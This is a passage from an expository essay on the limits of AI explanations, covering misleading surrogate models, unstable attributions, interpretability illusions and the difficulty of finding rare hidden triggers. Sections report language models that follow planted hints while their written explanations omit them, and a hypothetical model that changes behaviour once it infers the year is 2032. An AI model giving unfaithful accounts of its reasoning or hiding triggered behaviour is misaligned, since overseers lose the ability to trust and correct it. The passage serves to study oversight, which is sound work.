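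Rudin proposes calling surrogate models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. For decisions like bail, Rudin would replace secret scores such as COMPAS with readable ones, and reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

### Stating where the surrogate fails

One answer to Rudin's first objection is to tell users where the surrogate is reliable. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, extract a decision tree from a network and attach a fidelity estimate to every leaf. They set aside a third of the training data and use it to check how often the tree and the network agree. For each new case they calibrate the estimate twice, once assuming the network would answer yes and once assuming no. The two results form an interval, which is wide when there is little data. One leaf might read "yes, 97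 to 99%" and another "yes, 60 to 80%".

Their main example is a network with 91,456 parameters that predicts whether a molecule blocks an enzyme that helps break down drugs. The network was right 76.4% of the time and the surrogate decision tree 71.8%. Chemists screening thousands of candidate molecules don't need an explanation for every one. They can keep the molecules that fall in leaves where the tree closely matches the network and drop the rest, so a surrogate that fails in known places is still useful.

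This largely answers the complaint about the unknown 10%. Anyone who can query the model can also check directly whether the surrogate agrees with it on a particular case. But the intervals apply only to cases like those in the calibration data, and they don't address Rudin's other objection, because a leaf with 99% fidelity can still test a feature that the model ignores.

### A surrogate that left out race

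Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether explanations of this kind would mislead people who know the subject. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should and shouldn't use. All the students ruled out race and gender, and the facts they most wanted it to use were earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students wanted. It was a readable list of rules, so they could show it directly to some participants. They also built three surrogates that imitated its answers with different features. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate, along with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

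| What the student saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with neither | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with the wanted facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most who saw a surrogate without race or gender trusted the model anyway. Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Fidelity can't explain the gap, because the surrogate that led students to the right verdict scored less than one point higher than the one that misled them most.

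A proof in the paper shows that even perfect fidelity doesn't prevent this, because the surrogate can use a feature that always has the same value as the one the model uses. In practice, features are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a condition for imperfect copies. A misleading surrogate exists if

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here L(E, B) is how often the best surrogate of any kind disagrees with the model. ε_R is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute that avoids the prohibited features. ε_A is the extra disagreement from also keeping those features out of a readable explanation of the substitute. ε₊ is the most disagreement a user will accept. If the first three are 1%, 1% and 0.5%, the left side is 3.5%. A user who accepts any surrogate with more than 95% fidelity would therefore accept one that hides the model's use of race.

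A developer who supplies the surrogate can therefore choose a reassuring one without lying about its fidelity. Letting people ask their own questions seems to help. When six other students could explore different explanations of the same model, including explanations of how it treats defendants of different races, only one trusted it.

### Explanations that change from run to run

Explanations of single decisions can also change drastically when the input changes slightly and the model stays the same. Lakkaraju and Bastani cite two 2019 studies that found this. Some variation between similar inputs is legitimate. For example, turning on input 3 of the toy network lowers the Shapley values of inputs 1 and 2.

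Variation between repeated runs on the same model and input is harder to excuse, because it comes from the random choice of queries. Suppose the toy network has inputs 1, 2 and 7 on, and LIME tries only four altered copies, each of which happens to keep both inputs 1 and 7 or remove both. The best-fitting formula gives input 2 a weight of 0.5, but the copies don't show whether the other 0.5 belongs to input 1 or input 7. A formula that gives it all to input 7, which has no weight in the network, fits as well as one that gives it all to input 1. Another random draw would probably separate the two inputs and produce a different explanation.

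More queries reduce this problem, but how they are chosen still matters. In Burger's census experiment, which explained a model's decisions about 250 people, changing the sampling procedure altered the surrogates' weights without a comparable change in fidelity. Repeating the procedure is an easy way to find unstable explanations, but it won't catch an error that every run shares. When LIME starts from that input, it never turns on inputs 11 to 20, so it misses unit B every time.

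### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of attribution methods, you can't infer from a feature's score what would happen if the feature changed. With these methods, a positive score for "savings" in a loan decision doesn't imply that more savings would help, though people often read it that way.

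The theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over a set of reference cases, called the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, so the theorem applies to it too, even though it is an eclectic method that needs white-box access. It moves from the baseline to the case in small steps and adds up the model's gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each feature.

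Suppose a bank's model uses only an applicant's savings, and approves an applicant with no savings with probability 0.2 and one with $10,000 with probability 0.6. If the baseline is the applicant with no savings, any complete method gives the second applicant's savings a score of 0.4. The score is the same whether the probability rises steadily with savings or climbs to 0.8 at $5,000 and then falls, but more savings would help the applicant in the first case and hurt in the second. If the probability had fallen back to 0.2 at $10,000, the score would be zero even though the output was changing quickly there.

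The theorem states the problem as a test. Someone looks only at the attributions and has to say whether the output depends on a feature near a given case. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct yes, specificity is the chance of a correct no, and both refer to the model on which the test does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing yes at random 70% of the time, without looking at the model, gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which is as good as the theorem allows. The same limit applies when the question is whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

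The result applies to families of models flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way farther out, such as ordinary neural networks. It doesn't apply to linear models, where these methods give the right answer. It is also a worst-case result, so attributions could still be informative about networks trained in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets (five of tables and three of images) and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

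Plain gradients do have a guarantee, but only for changes that are small enough. Larger changes call for a more direct approach: to find out whether a feature matters near a case, set it to n random values near its current one and see whether the output moves. This never gives a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is how far the feature may move, and L is the steepest the model can be. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost rises quickly when features have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%.

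This remedy is purely behavioral. The weakness was in compressing many answers into one score per feature, which discards the information needed to answer the question. Some people use these scores when the stakes are high. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

### What language models write about their own answers

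When a language model explains its answer, the explanation is another output, so it is behavioral evidence and may not identify what caused the answer. Researchers can test whether it does by introducing a known cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The three models for which the paper reports the effect chose that option about 22% of the time without this cue, and 64 to 68 percentage points more often with it. When the models then completed a sentence explaining their choice, they mentioned the expert's opinion in 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of cases. Qwen3-8B, the model with the highest figure, mentioned the expert less often when it had followed the cue (3.1%) than when it had resisted it (16.7%).

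These are small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, and their explanations were at most 48 tokens long. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, state the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models do. But users may not see many of these statements. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, collected 10,506 answers in which 12 reasoning models had picked the wrong option that a hint pointed to. About two-thirds of the answers contained no words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases, such words appeared only in the reasoning text, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither the reasoning nor the answer.

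Young's figures are rough. A model could have picked some of those wrong options without the hint. Counting keywords also misses paraphrases of the hint, and it can include words such as "pattern" or "source" that appear for other reasons. The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. By keyword count, models acknowledged hints from a professor most often, but in an earlier study of the same questions and models, which used a language model as the judge, they acknowledged those hints least often.

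Reasoning effort also affects how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with cues about what the user would prefer. When the user stated the preference explicitly, the reasoning committed to the cue in 15% of cue-following answers at low effort, and in 60% and then 82% at higher settings. The model followed the cue about equally often at each setting. Longer reasoning gives a judge more text in which to find such a statement, which may explain part of the rise. Still, an overseer who read only the low-effort reasoning would have badly underestimated the cue's influence.

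Reasoning text can also include steps the model didn't rely on. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases in which a written step contained an error but the final answer was correct. Following the written steps would have led to a different answer, so the model must have corrected the error outside the text.

### Training a model to give plausible explanations

If a model's explanations point to the wrong evidence, a developer may try to train the model until its explanations point to the right evidence. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether such training also changes what the model relies on. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the clothing. They also added a shortcut, such as a colored square in the corner, that matched the correct answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training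 images.

The researchers penalized some networks during training when their attributions fell outside the clothing, and trained others with extra images that showed only the clothing. They then scored all the networks on images where the shortcut was random.

| Training method | Largest average gain in accuracy without the shortcut | Effect on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize attributions outside the clothing | 1.6 points | Share on the clothing rose by up to 14 points |
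| Practice on clothing-only images | 4.8 points | Smaller gains |

The penalty thus made the explanations look considerably better but did little to make the networks more reliable. To measure reliance directly, the researchers compared each network's accuracy on images showing only the clothing with its accuracy on images showing only the shortcut. Training on clothing-only images shifted reliance toward the clothing most clearly, mainly when the shortcut was a corner square or the background. It helped less when the shortcut was a tint over the whole image, because the tint stays on the clothing when everything else is hidden.

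Fidelity did not track plausibility or the network's reliance on spurious cues. In one setting, where the background matched the answer in 95% of training images, training on clothing-only images made a network more accurate and less dependent on the background, but the fidelity of all six explanation methods fell. An attribution map that highlights a colored square in the image looks implausible, but it is faithful if the network relies on the square.

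The penalty acted on gradients, and it improved gradient-based explanations more than those from LIME, SHAP or hiding parts of the image. So it makes sense to check a model with methods its developer didn't use in training. People can also mislead explanation tools on purpose. Dembinsky and colleagues note that attribution maps can be manipulated without a matching change in the model's behavior.

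### Sorting the failures by cause

Most of these failures have one or more of four causes, and each cause calls for a different check.

| Cause | Where it appeared | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated features | ProPublica's formula, where race may have stood in for age or for missing questionnaire items | Change one feature and hold the rest fixed |
| Omitted features | Surrogates without race or gender; self-explanations that leave out a cue | Vary the feature that the explanation leaves out |
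| Wrong test inputs | Baselines far from the case in SHAP and Integrated Gradients; impossible census records | Query realistic inputs close to the case |
| Rare cases | The toy network's unit B; the small region around an input that a local surrogate is meant to explain | Find such cases and score them separately |

The checks for correlated and omitted features require someone to submit altered inputs. ProPublica couldn't do that because it had only the recorded scores, not even black-box access to the scoring program. With that access, its journalists could have changed one questionnaire answer at a time and watched the score. The checks also require someone to suspect the right feature. The researchers who studied self-explanations knew what the explanations omitted because they had planted it.

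Rare cases are the hardest to deal with by queries alone, because a tester can score them separately only after finding some.

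## When have explanations from internals looked right and been wrong?

Reading the weights of the toy network reveals unit B, which queries usually miss. But a trained network's weights aren't designed to be readable, so an analyst has to interpret them, and the interpretation can be wrong even if every measurement is right.

### Early warnings

One of the first warnings concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. Most saliency methods use the network's gradients, so they need white-box access. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of image-recognition networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output backward. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same even though the networks had lost what they had learned.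 These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers. The signs of the scores, which indicate whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, stopped matching the original map almost immediately. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed this change.

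*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons in an early language model by collecting the ten sentences that activated each one most. A neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset. On Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with the dates of events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. The neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets.

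Random combinations of neurons looked as meaningful as individual neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the sentence sets for random combinations and 80% of those for individual neurons, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. BERT represents similar sentences by similar activations, so the top ten sentences for almost any combination resemble one another. The apparent meaning changes with the dataset because each dataset covers a different range of activations.

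In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested the common shortcut of simplifying a model's activations before interpreting them. They trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep, and reduced the numbers that control attention to their four most important dimensions. On bracket patterns from the training data, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

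A different simplification, which made the model attend to only one earlier bracket at a time, did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. An overseer who studied the simplified models would therefore have underestimated the original in the first case and overestimated it in this one. The researchers also found that simplified versions of models trained on Java code matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java.

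Written descriptions of neurons can also be wrong even when they have high confidence scores. Researchers had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 descriptions from the top-scoring 0.6%. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the examples that fit its description, and the description fit 50% of the examples on which the neuron fired.

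The confidence score missed these errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Very few random excerpts contain "2001", so this description would nearly always get a perfect score, even though half of it is wrong.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model used the neurons as described. In their example, an analyst runs the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but inserts a neuron's activation from the same prompt with the year 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should output 2001. On most of the tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Groups of neurons chosen by measuring which ones responded to the concept had much larger effects, so the model did contain relevant neurons,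 but the descriptions were poor at identifying them.

### Interpretable features in random models

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to help with neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the randomization test to them. The researchers trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on those of copies with random weights. They then had another language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder. They scored each description by whether the language model could use it to pick out the excerpts in which the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

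The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model but were further apart for the smallest. In a control version that gave each token new random starting numbers every time it appeared, the descriptions scored close to chance.

The control suggests that the interpretable features come from the tokens' starting vectors. In an ordinary random model, each token still has its own fixed starting vector, and the random layers don't erase it, so an autoencoder can find features that fire on one particular word. A description such as "fires on the word 'river'" can therefore be true without describing anything the model learned.

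Heap and colleagues also found that the features of random models mostly responded to one token or a few, at every layer. In trained models, the features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The researchers therefore conclude that a high average score can't show that features from trained models are meaningful, not that those features are meaningless.

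In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which determines what each feature adds to the reconstructed activations. The researchers trained versions in which one of these parts stayed at or near its random starting values. On a test of how well descriptions predict when features are active, they report 0.87 for the partly random autoencoders and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

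The partly random autoencoders also did well on a test that intervenes on the model by replacing some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit works, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. One likely reason is that the test includes a training step that selects which features to swap. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some selection may work even if the model uses none of them.

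These close matches depended on letting the decoder move a limited distance from its random start. When the decoder was frozen, the editing score fell to about 0.6, so training does contribute something. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

They also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. An overseer looking for a feature that is active only in rare, dangerous situations could easily miss it, even with an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well.

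### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper proposes a statistical test to prevent similar mistakes with neural networks. An analyst applies the same explanation method to B randomized copies of the network and calculates

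p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 100 copies score as well as the real network, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the real network.

The paper tries this test on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something from a layer's activations. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on randomized copies of the model. A review's words already contain much of the information about whether it is positive, and that information survives random layers.

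The test can also support a finding. Probes on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. In the last layers, they did clearly better than probes on copies of the model with the same token embeddings but random layers. This is evidence that the model's layers add geographic information beyond what the embeddings contain.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

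When several explanations all do better than chance, comparison with random networks can't show which to accept. To find out how many such explanations a network can have, Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every candidate.

One of their networks has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. It computes "exclusive or", which means that it outputs yes when exactly one input is on. There are several ways to do this in simpler steps:

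- Check whether at least one input is on, check whether both are, and output yes if only the first check succeeds.
- Check whether only the first input is on, check whether only the second is, and output yes if either check succeeds.

Both procedures always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. An analyst who reads the network's internals would hope to find out which procedure the network uses.

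In one of two searches, Méloux and colleagues started from the network and listed every circuit that gave all the right answers by itself. They found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its units as logical steps that fit the units' activations, and found 536 on average, or 45,543 in total.

Researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for groups of units that could hold their intermediate results. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

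Each of these explanations passed the usual test for its kind, yet most of them contradict one another. Choosing the simplest didn't narrow them down to one either.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. In the search that started from circuits, no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

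Language models have far more units but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to predict from these results how many explanations they allow. The researchers could not count the circuits of a large network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem might be less serious in language models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

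### Two pathways to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which the input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either unit alone would be enough to produce it.

The possible circuits are A alone, B alone, both units, and neither. The usual test sets everything outside the circuit to 0 and compares the outputs with those of the full network. A alone passes, because A still carries X to the output when B is 0. B alone passes for the same reason, and the circuit with both units passes because the test removes nothing. Only the empty circuit fails, since it outputs 0 when X is 1.

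Testing more ordinary inputs doesn't help, because there are only two and the three remaining circuits are right on both. Preferring small circuits makes matters worse, because it rules out the circuit with both units, which is the only complete description of the network, and leaves a tie between A and B. No general rule about what makes a good explanation can break the tie, because swapping A and B would leave the network unchanged.

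The solution is to set one unit to 1 while X is 0. The network then outputs 1, because one active unit is enough. Each circuit makes its own prediction about this:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted by A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted by B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted by A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
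| Predicted by neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting A to 1 rules out the circuit with B alone, which predicts that A has no effect. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with A alone. Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every column. A completeness score would also reveal the extra pathway, because the network still outputs 1 when X is 1 and an analyst holds A at 0.

The paper proves that adding interventions can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, and in this example adding them leaves only one. But the analyst here knows where both pathways are. In a large model, a second pathway might be active only in certain contexts. According to the paper, how to find the interventions that would reveal such a pathway is an open problem.

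### Different settings, different conclusions

A developer will normally submit only one explanation, and the overseer has to consider whether another competent analyst would have submitted a different one. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this for circuits.

The study starts from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documents describing, among other things, "the general logic of the AI system". A provider might base this description on a circuit. To find one, an analyst has to choose a search method, a way of ablating components, a measure of success, a cutoff for which connections to keep, and the wording of the test sentences. Mahale took every option from published software and ran 15,840 combinations on GPT-2 small, using the task that Miller and colleagues had examined, in which the model has to pick the right one of two names.

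In 8,279 of the combinations, no connection passed the cutoff. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into one of nine possible statements for the regulator. Each statement gave the layers where most of the circuit lay (early, middle or late) and classed the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed.

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements:

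F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of combinations that produced a statement, n is the number that produced a particular statement, and the sum is over all statements. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and six conclude "early layers" and four conclude "late layers". Then F = 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or about 53%.

For GPT-2, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the combinations, and the second, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. These two statements contradict each other about where in the model the behavior arises. For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

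Mahale proposes a criterion for deciding when such a statement is stable enough to file. The provider lists every defensible combination of settings, with a citation for each option, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. The statement is acceptable at tolerance α if

share of combinations that produce the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

A 20% tolerance would require at least 80% of the combinations to agree, so the GPT-2 statements fail by a wide margin. A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which settings are correct.

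Regulators could also try to make the statements more consistent by requiring everyone to use the same settings. Mahale calculated how much this would help:

| What all the combinations share | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The ablation method | 70.1% |
| The measure of success | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| The size of the circuit, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

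Standardizing any one setting leaves most of the disagreement. Circuit size matters more, but it results from the analysis, and analysts don't choose it directly. Even among circuits of equal size, analysts would disagree about the location in more than a quarter of pairs.

The circuits that the search methods found did have a lower flip rate (27.5%) than randomly chosen sets of connections matched for size in the same way (42.3%). So the methods detect something about the model, but not consistently enough for this purpose.

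Mahale tested another possible defense, that the circuits look different but do the same thing, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found when it varied the inputs. The test recorded which sentences each circuit completed correctly. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of the sentences on average, but this was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The circuits were therefore not interchangeable.

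Some features of the study may exaggerate the disagreement. It covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a Pythia model. Over half of the statements came from a single measure of success, because the other three usually produced no circuit. Miller and colleagues also showed, for this same task, that different ablations answer different questions, so two analysts who use different ablations can reach different conclusions without either being wrong. But this doesn't help a regulator much if the statement leaves out which question the analyst asked.

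Analysts' statements can also agree for uninformative reasons. A random set of 1,000 connections touches every component of GPT-2 small, so all such sets lead to the same statement and would pass a test of agreement perfectly. Agreement between analysts is a reasonable requirement for a filing, but the filing also needs a comparison with random circuits.

### Whether one explanation is enough

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, held by some researchers, that a model can have several acceptable explanations if each one lets people predict and control it. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

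This reply works if the competing explanations agree about every intervention that matters to the overseer. In the two-pathway example, an overseer who only wants to know which inputs lead to an output of 1 can use either explanation, "A alone" or "B alone". But suppose an output of 1 is dangerous and the developer disables A to prevent it. If "A alone" were the right explanation, this would work, but it won't, because B still carries the input to the output. An overseer who has to approve the repair needs to know about both pathways. If the available tests can't distinguish the explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

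The reply offers little support for the circuits in Mahale's study. On about 40% of sentences, one circuit in an average pair gave the correct completion and the other didn't. At least one of the two must have failed to match the model each time, so many of the circuits don't predict even the model's ordinary outputs well.

An explanation can also help people control a model without accurately describing how it works. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute about interventions that may activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. Critics objected that the resulting explanations misrepresent the model's mechanism. Defenders answered that the explanations could still be used to predict and manipulate the model's behavior. Such explanations would be enough for an overseer who wants to change that behavior, but not for one who wants to know what caused a particular decision.

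For some purposes, an overseer may not need to choose an explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work the same way without describing how either works. If a small model and a large one work the same way, an analyst could study the small one and apply the findings to the large one.

The method makes variants of each model by altering components that don't contribute to the behavior, then measures how easily a linear formula can convert one model's activations into another's. Two models score 1 if a variant is no closer to its own original than to the other model, and 0 if it is always closer to its own original.

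Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they built by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six designs sort the list, and the other two look for duplicates. Pairs of models with the same design got high scores. Pairs with two different sorting designs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting design and one duplicate-finding design averaged 0.01.

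Sun and Toneva then used the method on the task with the two names, for which earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain. The method also works only if someone has already found the circuit, because the analyst has to know which components can be altered without affecting the behavior. If the analyst has missed a second pathway, the altered components may include part of the mechanism.

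## What can each kind of explanation prove?

A tester can prove some claims with one or two queries. For example, they can prove that Weiss and colleagues' email network accepts "25.net", or that switching off input 1 changes the toy network's answer in a particular case. It is much harder to prove that a network never does something, or that an explanation always matches the network.

### What a clean run of random tests shows

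Suppose an explanation disagrees with a network on a share p of all inputs. The chance that N random tests all miss the disagreement is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

After N tests with no disagreement, an overseer can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/N, because if the rate were higher, all N tests would agree less than 5% of the time. This bound is about 1% after 300 tests and one in a million after 3 million. It doesn't depend on the network's size, and the tests need only black-box access.

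TREPAN's surrogate for the toy network, "yes if at least 2 of inputs 1 to 3 are on", is wrong on 1 in 2,048 random inputs. The probability that 1,000 random queries all miss the error is (2,047/2,048)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 61%. A tester needs 6,134 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After 1,000 clean tests, the overseer can correctly say that the error rate is below 0.3%, but can't tell from those tests that all the errors occur when inputs 11 to 20 are on together.

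The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose the network is used where inputs 11 to 20 are all on in one case out of ten. The surrogate is wrong in half of those cases, so its error rate is 5%. If 6,134 tests on the old distribution had found no errors, the tester would have put the rate below 0.05%, a hundred times lower.

### Rare cases without a hint

A tester who guesses well can do much better than random sampling. Switching on every input except 1 to 3 reveals unit B in one query, because B needs its inputs on and no input suppresses it.

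If B is instead a unit that fires on exactly one on/off pattern of 30 inputs, there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible patterns. If the tester has no reason to prefer one pattern over another, each failed query rules out only the pattern tried, so using earlier answers to choose later queries doesn't help. Any method that uses only queries must try about half of the patterns on average, or 537 million. At a million queries per second, this takes about nine minutes. With 60 inputs, it takes about 18,000 years.

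If the unit is simple, an analyst with the weights can immediately read the pattern from their signs. Suppose the unit has 30 inputs, with a weight of +1 from each that must be on and −1 from each that must be off. If 12 inputs must be on, the unit fires when the weighted sum is above 11.5.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about estimating the chance of rare failures, Hilton describes a more realistic version. A model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. To trigger this change, a tester would have to forge convincing documents from 2032, while someone reading the model's internals might find the branch responsible and remove it.

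But an analyst can't always work out the trigger from the weights. Hilton also mentions hash functions, which turn any input into a scrambled string of digits. The string is easy to calculate from the input, but no one knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given string. If a network acts badly only when the hash of its input matches a stored string, an analyst might discover that a trigger exists but be unable to produce an example.

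### Guarantees from ranges

Thrun's interval method passes ranges of possible activations through a network's layers. It can prove claims about every input in a region without running the network on each one. Thrun describes a search for such proofs that starts with very general claims and splits any it can't confirm into more specific ones.

Range calculations can test the claim that the toy network never outputs yes when inputs 1 to 3 are all off. Unit A's total is −3, so A is off. Unit B's total lies between −9.5 and 0.5, so B might fire, and the analysis can't yet confirm the claim. It then splits the cases by whether input 11 is on or off. If input 11 is off, B's total is at most −0.5, which proves the claim for that half of the cases. If it is on, the analysis splits on input 12, and so on. After ten splits, it has proved the claim for 130,944 of the 131,072 cases. In the other 128,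 inputs 11 to 20 are all on, and one more check proves that the network always outputs yes, so the claim is false. This takes about twenty range calculations, whereas 100 random tests would probably have found no counterexample.

These proofs are sound, meaning they never confirm a false claim about the network, but they can fail to confirm a true one. Suppose two units both copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the difference between them, so it is always zero. A forward pass that tracks only each unit's range puts the output anywhere between −1 and 1, because it doesn't track that the two units are always equal. Splitting the input's range in half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5, but takes two calculations. If a network has 30 inputs and each needs splitting once, there are 2³⁰ pieces to check, as many as there were patterns to query.

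### Why no known method is fast on every network

Some networks would defeat an exact analysis even with full access to the weights. We can build one from a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "input 1 is on, or input 2 is off, or input 3 is on", and the question is whether any setting of the inputs meets them all. For this condition, add a hidden unit that fires when

x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ − 0.5 > 0

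The network has a similar unit for every other condition, and it outputs yes only if all the hidden units fire. It can output yes if and only if the puzzle has a solution. This puzzle is known as satisfiability, and every known algorithm for it takes impractically long on some large instances. The network needs only one hidden layer, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

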